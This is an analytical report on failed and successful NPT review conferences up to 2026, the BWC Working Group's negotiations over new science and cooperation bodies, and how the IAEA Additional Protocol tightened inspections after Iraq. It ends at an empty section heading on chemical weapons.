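NPT parties failed to agree on substance in 2015, 2022 and 2026. Before 2022 they had never failed twice in a row. Many of the governments that adopted the nuclear ban treaty by majority vote kept attending NPT conferences, where any party could still block a text.

The table covers all eleven review conferences. For those up to 1995 it relies mainly on Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*.

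| Year | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Final declaration, with reservations attached | States that disliked parts of the president's text recorded their views and let it pass |
| 1980 | No agreement | Whether the nuclear-weapon states were complying with Article VI |
| 1985 | Final declaration, with disagreements recorded | Compromises on disarmament and on attacks on nuclear facilities |
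| 1990 | No agreement | A nuclear test ban |
| 1995 | Three decisions and a resolution, but no review | Indefinite extension of the treaty |
| 2000 | Complete final document | A private bargain on disarmament among twelve states |
| 2005 | No agreement | Whether the commitments of 2000 still applied |
| 2010 | Action plan agreed, review left to the president | Separating future steps from the review |
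| 2015 | No agreement | A conference on a Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No agreement | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No agreement | A sentence about Iran |

Published counts of successful conferences differ because 1995 and 2010 are hard to classify. Human Rights Now's *Report on The Tenth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2022) counts five adopted final documents in the first ten conferences, including the 1995 decisions. NTI's *The NPT Review Process* lists only 1975, 1985 and 2000 as years when the parties agreed on how they had carried out the treaty. UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* uses the strictest test, and only the 2000 conference meets its requirement of agreement without caveats on both the past and the future.

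In 1985 the parties reached consensus by recording their disagreements. Near the end of the conference, they were still divided over disarmament and attacks on nuclear facilities. Israel had bombed an Iraqi installation in 1981, and Iran accused Iraq, with which it was at war, of attacking its unfinished power plant. The non-aligned and neutral states had drafted resolutions calling for a moratorium on nuclear tests and a freeze on arsenals. They agreed not to demand a vote, and in return the conference printed both drafts directly after the final declaration. It also attached statements by Iran and Iraq.

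One scholar quoted by UNIDIR called this a "bogus consensus". That is fair on the test ban, because a text that records a disagreement cannot establish a shared view. But the method let delegates keep the rest of what they had negotiated despite one or two disputes.

### The Middle East in 2015 and Ukraine in 2022

In 2015 the parties disagreed about a conference on a Middle East zone, which they had planned to hold in 2012 but never held. The draft final document instructed the UN Secretary-General to convene that conference by March 2016, even if the region's governments had not agreed on an agenda. The United States, supported by Britain and Canada, objected to the deadline and blocked consensus. It was unwilling to let the parties impose a meeting on Israel, which had the most at stake but is not a party to the NPT.

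Arab states later took the idea to the UN General Assembly, where they needed only a majority. In 2018 the Assembly set up a separate conference on the zone, and according to Rauf it had held six sessions by 2025. The conference gave supporters of the zone somewhere to negotiate, but Israel, whose nuclear weapons they most want to remove, has declined to take part.

The pandemic delayed the next review conference from 2020 to August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russian forces had occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe. Russia alone blocked the final draft, objecting to its references to the occupation. The conference president had negotiated much of the draft behind closed doors, partly at Finland's diplomatic mission, and SIPRI notes that this drew criticism, as it had in 2015.

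### How the 2026 draft shrank

Do Hung Viet, the president in 2026, tried to avoid some of these problems. He issued a 13-page first draft on 5 May, at the start of the second week, and consulted all the regional and political groups instead of a select few. The next draft, on 13 May, was 14 pages because he had added delegations' suggestions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. The last draft was eight pages long, and he circulated it at midnight as the final day began.

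Viet wanted a short text on principles, so some of the cuts were only stylistic. Accounts by the United Nations, Rauf and Elbahtimy (2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*) show that other cuts removed commitments.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament talks | Urgent disarmament and a successor to New START | "Constructive dialogue" that could lead to later discussions |
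| Humanitarian consequences | Those of any use of nuclear weapons | Those of nuclear war |
| Reports by the nuclear-weapon states | Interactive discussion in every review cycle | A private session in the next cycle only |
| Nuclear sharing | A note that discussion continued | Nothing |
| North Korea | Denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula | Nothing |
| Zaporizhzhia | The IAEA's five safety principles for the plant | General wording on attacks on nuclear facilities |

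Viet also removed criticism of the expansion and modernisation of arsenals, along with references to no first use, human control of nuclear weapons and moratoriums on producing fissile material.

The final draft's wording on disarmament talks ended up weaker than the treaty's. Article VI requires parties to pursue negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points out that the draft's fourth paragraph contained no request for the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate. Adopting the paragraph would not have changed their legal duty, since it was worded as a recommendation and the draft still referred to Article VI. But the five states could have quoted the paragraph whenever someone accused them of failing to negotiate.

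*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five states worked together on these cuts even though they agreed on little else. The United States accused China of building up its arsenal and of secretly testing a weapon in 2020. China replied that it had "no interest" in the multilateral talks Washington proposed. Russia objected to the phrase "total elimination" and wanted "ultimate and complete elimination", which would have brought back "ultimate", the word the New Agenda countries had struggled to remove in 2000.

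Other governments did win one argument with the United States, which tried to delete support for the test-ban treaty. So many delegations resisted that the final draft still called on the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the treaty and refrain from testing.

### The sentence about Iran

The IAEA's Board of Governors had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The United States and Israel then bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again starting in February 2026. On the first day of the conference, the American delegation objected at length to Iran's appointment as one of more than 30 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post.

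Earlier drafts had covered both Iran's violations and the attacks on its facilities. By the last day, Viet had replaced these passages with one paragraph on compliance, in brackets to show that it was still in dispute. It ended with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping them. Iran refused to be the only country named, and wanted the conference to condemn the attacks.

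The sentence added little in one sense, because every non-nuclear-weapon state has already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. But the word "never" went further than the treaty, which allows parties to withdraw. Iran could also fairly object to a text that mentioned its violations but not that two nuclear-armed states had bombed inspected facilities. The Americans could reasonably argue that a conference that reviews compliance can hardly ignore the most serious open case, and many other governments shared their concern.

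Viet could have put the draft forward unchanged, forcing Iran to object in public, or deleted the sentence first and left the United States to object. Elbahtimy describes this choice as one of a president's strongest sources of influence, because no government wants to be seen wrecking the conference alone. In 2000 the threat of exposure had helped persuade Russia to shift its position.

Viet decided not to put the draft forward because he had realised there was no consensus and wanted to remain neutral. "No one blocked consensus," he told reporters. Rauf reports that China suggested this course. According to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026), some delegations thanked Viet for not deepening their divisions. He may well have judged that making two governments that had just been at war object openly would not change their positions. But his decision also let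 both of them avoid a formal objection, which makes it slightly easier to refuse next time.

The American delegate then proposed adopting paragraphs 37 to 43, on the review process, as a separate decision. Under those paragraphs, delegates would have discussed the nuclear-weapon states' reports in person at the next conference. Japan supported the idea. Russia opposed it, and China rejected what it called a "selective approach" to a package. Viet concluded that there was no consensus on this either.

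### Why agreement has become harder

Wars decided the outcomes of the 2022 and 2026 conferences. Chatham House's *Why a stalling NPT is a wake-up call for global security* (2023) argues that governments used to be better at keeping other disputes out of treaty negotiations. The 1985 conference supports this, since Iran and Iraq let the declaration pass while they were at war with each other. However, neither had nuclear weapons, and both superpowers wanted the treaty to succeed. In 2022 and 2026, a nuclear-weapon state was fighting in the war that divided the conference. It could block any text that criticised its conduct, and it had enough diplomatic weight to withstand the complaints.

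The 2015 dispute fits this explanation less well. The Middle East zone had been part of the NPT bargain since 1995, so Arab states were asking for something the parties had already promised, not bringing in an outside issue.

The governments that caused the three failures also lost little as a result. When a state blocks a final document, the treaty stays in force, the state's rivals remain bound not to spread nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspections continue. The state mainly faces criticism, much of it from governments whose opinion it already discounts.

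Delegates treat the text as a package, on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", as Elbahtimy puts it. This makes each refusal more damaging, because one disputed sentence can block wording on the test ban, reactor safety and peaceful uses that nobody would have opposed on its own. The parties avoided this in 1995 and 2010 by giving up on an agreed review and adopting the rest. The United States attempted the same in 2026, but only after the negotiations had collapsed, when the other delegations had nothing left to trade.

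The nuclear-weapon states' resistance to specific commitments probably did more to weaken the 2026 text than to prevent its adoption. Rauf calls Iran only the proximate cause of the failure and blames these states for stripping the draft of meaning. The United States said it was ready to accept the final draft, and Russia described it as "a serious compromise". Many non-nuclear states were disappointed, but they had accepted similar texts before. Without the dispute over Iran, the conference might well have adopted a weak document, though Viet mentioned difficulties in more than one section.

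The draft's weakness still mattered, because few governments would fight for it. Elbahtimy describes widespread indifference among the treaty's traditional supporters. If delegates had gained more from the text, they would have had a stronger reason to press Washington and Tehran to compromise. The disagreement also extends beyond the draft's wording, and the European Leadership Network's *How opposing views on nuclear deterrence fracture the non-proliferation regime* (2025) describes the dispute over nuclear deterrence as a structural cause of the deadlock.

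### Why a vote would have been difficult

About 130 states took part in 2026, so 87 votes would have met the two-thirds rule if all of them had voted. Timing the vote would have been harder, because the rules require a 48-hour delay before a vote and delegations usually save their last concessions for the final day. To hold a vote by Friday evening, Viet would have had to declare a deadlock by Wednesday, when many people still expected a compromise.

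Voting would also have changed the negotiations. A majority could have restored the deleted paragraphs on disarmament, condemned the attacks on Iran or named Israel. Another majority might have condemned Iran. Most groups of states would expect to lose a vote on at least one subject. In 1985 the delegates understood that voting on the remaining disputes would make a consensus declaration impossible, and they compromised instead.

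A text adopted despite American or Iranian objections would also have carried little weight as an interpretation of the treaty. Even when the issue is the review process itself, a majority cannot make Russian and Chinese diplomats answer questions about their reports.

Governments nevertheless keep the voting rule. They adopt rules of procedure for each conference, and in 2025 the preparatory committee reached consensus on reusing the previous set, according to a United Nations summary record. Abolishing the rule would also require agreement, and no government gains much from raising the subject.

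### Attempts to repair the review process

The 2022 conference did create a working group on the review process, which met in Vienna in July 2023 but agreed on no recommendations. In 2025 the chair of the preparatory committee, Harold Agyeman of Ghana, proposed a decision on the same subject, but the parties did not adopt it (Reaching Critical Will, *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*).

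On 21 May 2026, the day before the conference ended, the Netherlands presented another plan on behalf of 31 mostly European states. They wanted strict time limits, early drafts, an agenda carried over between meetings and a standing group of chairs, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026). They also proposed holding the next conference in 2030, after two preparatory meetings instead of three. Elbahtimy was surprised that they formally proposed the new timetable, since basic consultations would have shown that it lacked consensus. The parties kept three preparatory meetings, from 2028 to 2030, and set the conference for 2031.

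Some of these reforms would make meetings more productive, but the 2026 conference gives reason to doubt that they would produce agreement. Viet had already enforced time limits, circulated an early draft and consulted widely. Even Rauf, who condemns almost everything else about the conference, praises how Viet ran it. It still ended without agreement, as did the 2022 conference, where the draft came late and the bargaining was private.

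Regular questioning of the nuclear-weapon states about their reports would have been a more valuable change, because it would not depend on a final document every five years. The parties nearly agreed on a limited version, but it failed along with the rest of the package.

### Does failure matter?

Before the 2026 conference, Viet warned that after another failure "we may lose the credibility of the NPT itself". Agyeman had said that the parties needed to agree on an outcome document. After the conference, the American delegate suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance. Elbahtimy thinks it is complacent to argue that the treaty works perfectly well without agreed outcomes, because the treaty's strength depends on governments continuing to accept its authority.

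Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said on the closing day that the legal obligations remain, but warned that the nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume others would keep their promises if they themselves did not disarm. Her legal point is correct, because a failed conference does not amend the treaty, release any party from it or cancel the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010.

The treaty kept gaining parties after earlier review conferences failed. It had 112 parties at the failed conference of 1980 and 131 five years later. Another 38 states, including China and France, joined between the failed conference of 1990 and 1995. The end of the Cold War explains much of that second increase. Today almost every state is a party, so a loss of confidence would have to show up in some way other than fewer states joining.

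Smetana and O'Mahoney (2021), in *NPT as an antifragile system*, go further and argue that some challenges make the treaty stronger. They borrow the concept of "antifragility", which means that a system improves under a certain amount of stress. They trace how other governments responded on two occasions when a state broke the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons.

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had helped build. Canada cut off nuclear assistance, and the main nuclear exporters created what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. The United States and Canada also pressured Italy, South Korea and Japan into ratifying the NPT within two years. In 1991 inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, which ordinary inspections had missed. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which was in force in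 136 states by the end of 2020.

Smetana and O'Mahoney argue that a shock can help the treaty when governments jointly condemn a violation and then agree on new rules. They warn that constant stress, or a challenge by a core member, could overwhelm this mechanism. Their evidence concerns violations of the treaty, not failed conferences. Their argument is therefore a poor defence of what happened in 2022 and 2026, when delegates could not agree on what to condemn. Both disputes also involved nuclear-weapon states, which are core members.

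The same cases suggest that the treaty can adapt without its review conferences. Exporting countries met among themselves after India's test, and the IAEA wrote the Additional Protocol. Governments could use those bodies again, although *Durable Institution Under Fire*, published by the Belfer Center, links the regime's past adaptability to the dominance of one or two world powers.

The record of withdrawals offers little support for the gloomiest warnings. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal, in 2003, three years after the most successful review conference. The failed conferences of 2015 and 2022 led to no withdrawals.

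Safeguards have suffered a serious setback, but the conferences did not cause it. After the attacks on Iran, the IAEA lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning it can no longer fully account for the country's nuclear material. An agreed document in New York would not have restored the inspectors' access. As the Arms Control Association argues, governments have to settle that dispute through longer negotiations elsewhere.

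The evidence on governments' interest in nuclear weapons is more worrying. By June 2026 ten NATO countries, including Germany, Poland and Sweden, were consulting France about supporting its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). They were seeking the protection of an ally's weapons, not building their own, mainly because they feared Russia and doubted the United States. A final document would probably not have changed their minds.

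Failed conferences may still do harm slowly. Research summarised by Uppsala University (2026) suggests that norms decay when states challenge them and nobody punishes the violation. A review conference is one of the few places where almost every government can condemn a breach together, and the parties have not done so since 2010. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (2022) sensibly called the effect of the 2022 failure on the treaty's legitimacy "somewhat imponderable" but certainly not positive.

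A weak agreement can do harm too. *The False Binary* (2026), published by the London think tank BASIC, argues that an outcome's substance matters more than its form. If the parties had adopted the last draft of 2026, the nuclear-weapon states could have cited a newer, softer text instead of the commitments of 2000 and 2010. Because the conference failed, the older wording is still the latest that all the parties have accepted.

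That wording is also becoming out of date. The parties agreed on it before Russia occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Iran's inspected facilities were attacked and New START expired. Their next chance to update it at a review conference is in 2031, which will be 21 years after their last substantive agreement.

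## The BWC Working Group, 2022 to 2026

NPT parties failed to agree on a final document in August 2022. BWC parties agreed on one four months later, although the war in Ukraine divided them too. They created a Working Group, open to every party, to prepare measures that would strengthen the Convention. By the end of August 2026, its members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of their report's text. The rest includes most of the hard political questions, and the group has one more week, from 7 to 11 December 2026, to settle it.

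### What the parties agreed in 2022

The parties reached consensus largely by postponing decisions. They adopted no declaration on how they understood the Convention's articles. In a statement carried in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, the US government called the result a step forward but noted that it left out some American proposals.

The conference president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, later recalled that the parties had come close to establishing two permanent bodies but were not ready to do so. One would review new science and advise the parties, and the other would support peaceful cooperation under Article X. The conference told the Working Group to recommend how to set up both.

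The mandate, which the BWC Working Group reproduces in its 2025 draft, also lists seven topics: cooperation under Article X, science and technology, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national implementation, assistance under Article VII, and institutions and money. The group could propose "possible legally-binding measures" as well as voluntary ones on any of these topics. The mandate gave it 15 meeting days a year for four years, required it to work by consensus, and set a preferred deadline of the end of 2025. The group could only make recommendations, which are for the 2027 review conference to decide on, or an earlier special conference if the parties ask for one.

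The long list helped in 2022 because it included something each group of governments wanted. But it has also made the report harder to finish, since a government can withhold consent on one topic until it gets what it wants on another.

### How the science body would work

The design has changed from draft to draft. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) and the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript, give most of the current details. A question about new DNA-synthesis machines, for example, would go through these stages:

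1. The review conference sets the main topics, and the parties can approve others between conferences.
2. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts studies the question. It meets in Geneva twice a year, for three days each time, and online as often as necessary.
3. If the question needs specialists, a temporary working group can examine it. Its members normally get 60 days' notice but can agree to start sooner.
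4. The committee reports to the Review Group, a larger body of experts appointed by the parties, which meets for four days a year.
5. The Review Group reports to the parties every year, and the next review conference receives a compilation covering all five years.

Delegates bargained over the annual reports. Russia and Cuba wanted the reports to go to the review conference, and Russia pointed out that Article XII gives that conference the task of considering new science. Britain objected that saving up five annual reports would seriously undermine the advice. Niger suggested annual reports followed by a consolidated one, and delegates accepted a very similar compromise the next day. Governments could respond to an annual report in their own laws and laboratories, but they would still need a review conference to reach a new joint understanding.

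Governments would nominate the committee's members, who would act in a personal capacity. Several delegations want members to declare conflicts of interest, which Canada described as routine in science. Russia answered that rivals could block an expert's work with groundless accusations, and that nomination by a government was a sufficient guarantee. The group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, wondered whether anyone would punish the scientist or the country for a false declaration. The American delegate made the good point that declarations are meant to let governments judge advice in light of the adviser's background. Declarations can do that even if nobody enforces them.

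Most delegations that spoke on the committee's membership wanted it to reflect all regions and both sexes, though they disagreed about the wording. Only the United States opposed any mention of either. Uganda's delegate said he would be shocked if experts discussed outbreaks that affected countries like his without anyone from those countries present.

The draft would also require each review conference to decide whether to renew the science body's mandate. In February some delegates had preferred to let the body continue until a conference decided to end it. Because the parties decide by consensus, a single government's objection could close the body under the draft's rule but would keep it open under the alternative.

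### Cooperation, staff and verification

The cooperation body would have a similar structure, partly because some governments insist on equal prominence for the two bodies. A broad Advisory Group would discuss needs and problems, a small Steering Group would oversee the work, and a fund would pay for it. India reminded delegates that they had first discussed financing the fund from the parties' compulsory dues and had switched to voluntary contributions to seek consensus.

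In February, delegates accepted a paragraph that would give the Implementation Support Unit a larger role and more staff, though the paragraph leaves the numbers blank. They also agreed on a single online portal for offers of peaceful cooperation and of help after an attack. Donations would pay for building the portal and the parties' dues for running it.

The proposals on verification are much less advanced. Under them, the 2027 conference would create another working group, open to all parties, to study compliance and verification. Delegates have therefore spent much of their time negotiating what that group may discuss rather than what inspectors could do.

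### From half the text to nine-tenths

The group missed its 2025 target. According to an article excerpted by Longterm Wiki, a single government undermined a year's progress on the final evening of the December 2024 session. A year later, delegates ran out of time as they reached page 21 of a 29-page draft, with about half the text agreed (CBW Events, 2025). They added a session in February 2026, using days planned for August.

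In the chair's drafts, green marks text that delegates have accepted in a formal meeting, yellow marks text they have accepted informally, and the rest remains open. The share of text in green or yellow rose from about 60% to 75% in February, and to 93.5% at the August session. The August figure is 98.2% if it includes text in brackets, which delegates still dispute.

These figures overstate how close the parties are to a deal. Delegates accept each green passage provisionally and are not committed to it unless they agree on the whole report. On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm passages they had already accepted in private. Meyer closed the meeting early and told everyone to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. Three days later he predicted that some delegations would reopen green text in December.

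The percentages also measure the amount of text, not its importance. Two disputed words, "by consensus", could affect the new bodies more than several agreed pages. Delegates have sometimes reached agreement by weakening a passage. An earlier draft had them "endorse" the Tianjin guidelines for scientists' codes of conduct. The October 2025 draft used "welcome", and by August the verb was "acknowledge", which China described as its limit. Iran preferred "take note", and the United States wanted to delete the sentence.

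Practical problems also slowed the work. In August up to five small groups negotiated at once, while some delegations had only one person available. Australia at first rejected a compromise on the CBMs because it had not been in the room when others drafted it, but sent word before the session closed that it could agree. Diplomats also change posts every few years. CBW Events reports that by February perhaps only a handful of those present had taken part in the briefings on scientific advice held before the 2022 conference.

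### Sanctions and export controls

Governments have argued about trade in biological equipment for decades. Some importing states want to be able to challenge a refused export licence, while exporting states want to keep control of the decision. Cuba, Iran and others also want the report to address "unilateral coercive measures", the diplomatic term for sanctions that states impose on their own authority.

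In August, India and Norway mediated between a group that included the United States, France, Australia and Germany and another that included Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China. They built their proposal largely from sentences that parties had accepted at earlier review conferences or in the Chemical Weapons Convention, so neither side could easily call the wording unacceptable. The proposal on transfers was mainly that parties should avoid hampering one another's economic development and scientific cooperation, and should keep their transfer rules consistent with the Convention.

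A transcript published by the United Nations (2026) shows that delegates still disagreed on many points. Cuba succeeded in replacing "purposes not prohibited under this Convention" with "peaceful purposes". China wanted transfer rules to be consistent with Article X in particular, which would have stressed the duty to cooperate. Iran agreed and asked for a specific mention of export control regimes. Uganda preferred broad wording because assistance under Article VII also involves transfers. The United States proposed adding that national controls are important for preventing the spread of biological weapons, and Belarus asked who would judge whether a control served that purpose.

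By the end of the session, delegates had agreed on the introduction and one of the two points. They had not settled how the cooperation body would discuss trade restrictions. Australia wanted the body's members to consider "challenges" to cooperation, whereas Cuba wanted "obstacles", which suggests more strongly that another government put them there. The United States wanted the text to say that the Advisory Group "may" report on cooperation, and Iran wanted "will".

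None of this wording would require a government to grant a licence or lift a sanction. Each side is mainly trying to stop the other from citing the text in later arguments.

### Who may give money

The fund needs donors, but the parties disagree about who may contribute and what influence donors should have. The Netherlands wants to allow contributions from non-parties, especially the European Union, and said it would probably give nothing itself if the EU could not contribute. In August the United States was the only delegation to speak against a wider pool of donors, and CBW Events found its reasons unclear.

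Under a proposal discussed in February, a party that gave more than 10% of the fund's annual target could observe the Steering Group. For a donor that was not a party, the threshold would be 20%. Supporters thought donors would hesitate to give money unless they could see something of how the group used it. Others feared the largest donors would gain too much influence, and Russia objected to letting observers speak at BWC meetings at all. India suggested giving outside donors a place in the Advisory Group instead, which would keep the Steering Group small. Canada and South Africa led talks on the fund but had no agreement by the end of the August session.

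### Consensus and the annual meeting

The parties also disagree about whether the new bodies must act by consensus. In February some delegates wanted to require consensus even for scientific reports, although many of them would have accepted a report that set out the experts' differing views. A strict consensus rule would be a serious mistake, because one expert, or the government that nominated that expert, could keep an inconvenient finding out of a report.

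The issue has spread to other parts of the text. On the last day of the August session, Pakistan presented compromise wording on the science body. Russia objected that one paragraph was linked to the principle of consensus, and Germany asked for brackets around the words "by consensus". Russia then insisted on returning to the chair's earlier version. Earlier that week, Russia had refused to confirm a list of up to ten reserve experts until other delegations confirmed an unrelated paragraph.

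Governments also disagree about the annual meeting of the parties. Some want it to supervise the new bodies and take decisions between review conferences. In August the United States proposed sending the science reports to this meeting, and South Korea supported the proposal. Russia, Cuba and Iran opposed it, and Russia called the meeting's powers highly contentious.

If a review conference failed to appoint the Reporting Committee, an annual meeting with the power to decide could try again within a year, as the 2017 meeting did when the 2016 conference could not agree on a work programme. If the annual meeting lacked that power, the committee might remain empty for five years.

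### Binding verification

The 2022 mandate mentioned legally binding measures but did not guarantee any. When the chair kept that wording in the 2026 draft, some delegates revived an old objection that no voluntary verification system is effective. Others replied that a system with a binding core could also have voluntary parts, and that the future working group should be free to explore them. In August the United States questioned the term "legally-binding", while India asked that any arrangement apply equally to all parties.

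Delegates also disagreed about what to verify. In February the United States proposed that the future group concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them. Many delegations objected. Some noted that other articles also contain prohibitions, while others wanted to verify every article, including Article X, even though it has no agreed standard. The Dutch delegation eventually found a compromise based on the language of Article I, and delegates accepted nearly all of the list of subjects for discussion. They left open whether the resulting measures could be binding.

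Before the August session, CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections at recent meetings. The two governments had also just promised to cooperate more closely on the BWC. By then, the United States was also an obstacle. No other delegation shared its position on donors or on representation in the science body, and it declined to accept the Indian and Norwegian text on the cooperation body.

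### Artificial intelligence in the talks

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. In August 2026 the United States and Germany arranged a lunchtime event on AI tools alongside the Working Group. The programme published by UNODA distinguished practical near-term uses from more ambitious ones that would need more mature models and better data.

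AI software could help with work that no central body does now. It might compare a government's CBM return with its scientists' publications and point out a laboratory that the return omitted. But many returns are missing or incomplete, and an omission can have an innocent explanation. Other governments would also have to trust the model and whoever chose its data. AI could help a government decide what to ask, but checking the answer would still require access to the site, which the parties have not agreed on.

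When he opened the August session, Meyer cited recent reports that people had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that such abilities might advance faster than governments could understand and control them. The Convention already bans weapons made from such viruses, but the parties lack a shared way to assess how soon and how easily someone could make one.

For now, they rely on informal briefings. The August programme included one with speakers from the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The briefing's organiser, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, wrote that AI was beginning to reduce the practical know-how and planning needed to misuse biology. The briefing lasted 45 minutes, before the day's formal meeting began. The proposed science body could study the same question for months and report to every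 party, including those whose only delegate could not attend the briefing.

### What happens in 2027

If delegates agree by 11 December, their report will go to the review conference in 2027. The annual meeting of the parties, from 14 to 16 December, will set the conference dates. None of the new bodies can start work until the conference approves them.

Even then, the science body could face a long delay because of how its members would be appointed. Under the procedure gaining support in February, governments would nominate experts, the body's chair would compile a list, and the review conference would adopt it. But the body cannot have a chair before it exists, and only a review conference can create it. If the 2027 conference created the body and then followed this procedure, it would have no list to adopt, and the appointments would have to wait for the next review conference, due in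 2032. For the first appointments, the parties could avoid this delay by collecting nominations and choosing a chair before the 2027 conference. They could also let an annual meeting make the appointments, but Russia, Cuba and Iran do not want to give it that power.

If delegates fail to agree in December, the Working Group's mandate will end without a report. The 2027 conference could still take up the unfinished draft, but it would face the same disputes with far less time to resolve them. In August, according to a UN transcript, Bencini warned the group that the process could implode and return the parties to where they stood in 2021. He may have exaggerated to encourage compromise, though many governments would probably be reluctant to pay for another four years of talks.

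Some individual delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would work better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which could be a basis for investigating alleged use and for scientific advice. The Protocol has no article on peaceful cooperation, so governments would not have to balance one new body against another. But many developing countries support the present package largely because of that balance.

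## How standing technical bodies update arms-control rules

The scientific body that BWC parties are negotiating would only give advice. Two permanent organisations that employ weapons inspectors can do more, because governments have let them change some rules between review conferences. The IAEA wrote stronger rules for nuclear inspections in the 1990s, which each state may accept or refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, has a procedure for changes that can bind all 193 parties without ratification. The parties used it in 2019 to put the Novichok nerve agents under inspection.

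### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was an NPT party with a full safeguards agreement when it tried to build a bomb in the 1980s. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared, much of it at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium in secret. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

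The IAEA's Board of Governors responded first by approving measures that existing agreements allowed, such as wiping surfaces in declared plants to look for traces of undeclared work. In May 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text for measures that needed new legal authority. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), the protocol is meant to let inspectors give assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities.

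Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, a government mainly reports its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Under the Additional Protocol, it also reports its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, every building on a nuclear site, and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or with two hours' notice for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also request environmental samples from undeclared places. With these rights, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have entered an unfamiliar building the same day they asked about it.

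### One acceptance at a time

The Board could write the model protocol, but it needed a state's consent to add duties to that state's safeguards agreement, which is a treaty between the state and the Agency. The Board approves a state's protocol, the state signs it, and in many countries the parliament must then approve it.

The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that the time between Board approval of an additional protocol and its entry into force varies widely. Australia signed its protocol on 23 September 1997, the day the Board approved it, and brought it into force 80 days later. The Board approved Algeria's in September 2004, but Algeria did not sign until February 2018 and had not brought it into force by the end of 2024.

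On 30 June 2025 the IAEA counted 144 states with an additional protocol in force, only eight more than at the end of 2020. Of these, 138 also had comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all of a state's nuclear material. The other six were the five nuclear-weapon states and India. The number with both had reached 140 by June 2026, after Somalia and Guinea joined, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*. Few of the states still without a protocol will be easy to recruit. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* found 47 states at the end of 2024 that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force.

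Even after a protocol enters into force, the Agency needs years of information and visits before it will state that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, a finding it calls the "broader conclusion". In 2026 the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted that the Agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others.

The same pattern applies to smaller reforms. States with very little nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol" that suspends most inspections. The Board tightened the standard version more than 20 years ago, but governments were still amending their own protocols in 2025. By contrast, the Board can act on an expert group's advice to change the Additional Protocol's lists of equipment and manufacturing activities that governments must report. Those changes take effect for everyone four months later.

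### Why NPT conferences could not make the protocol compulsory

Article III of the NPT does not specify everything a safeguards agreement must contain, so the parties could have agreed to read it as now calling for the Additional Protocol as well. Any party without a protocol could have blocked that reading.

According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil opposes making the Additional Protocol a standard for IAEA safeguards because it regards the protocol as voluntary. South Africa, which concluded its own in 2002, also treats it as voluntary but wants every state to have one. The 2010 review conference's action plan only encouraged parties to join. The 2022 conference's draft, which was not adopted, went no further and called concluding a protocol "the sovereign decision of any State".

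The resistance is partly about fairness, since a compulsory protocol would add to the inspections of non-nuclear-weapon states while the disarmament of the five nuclear-weapon states still went unchecked. Supporters can answer that ordinary safeguards failed in Iraq and that a neighbour's secret programme threatens non-nuclear states first. Their argument is stronger on security grounds, but a review conference still cannot override a state's refusal. Even if the parties had agreed on a reading of Article III, it would have been up to each government to conclude its own protocol.

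Voluntary acceptance works least well with the states under the most suspicion. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and later applied it provisionally under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. The United States left that deal in 2018. In February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the protocol within days, according to a timeline by the broadcaster KVIA.

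### A faster procedure for chemicals

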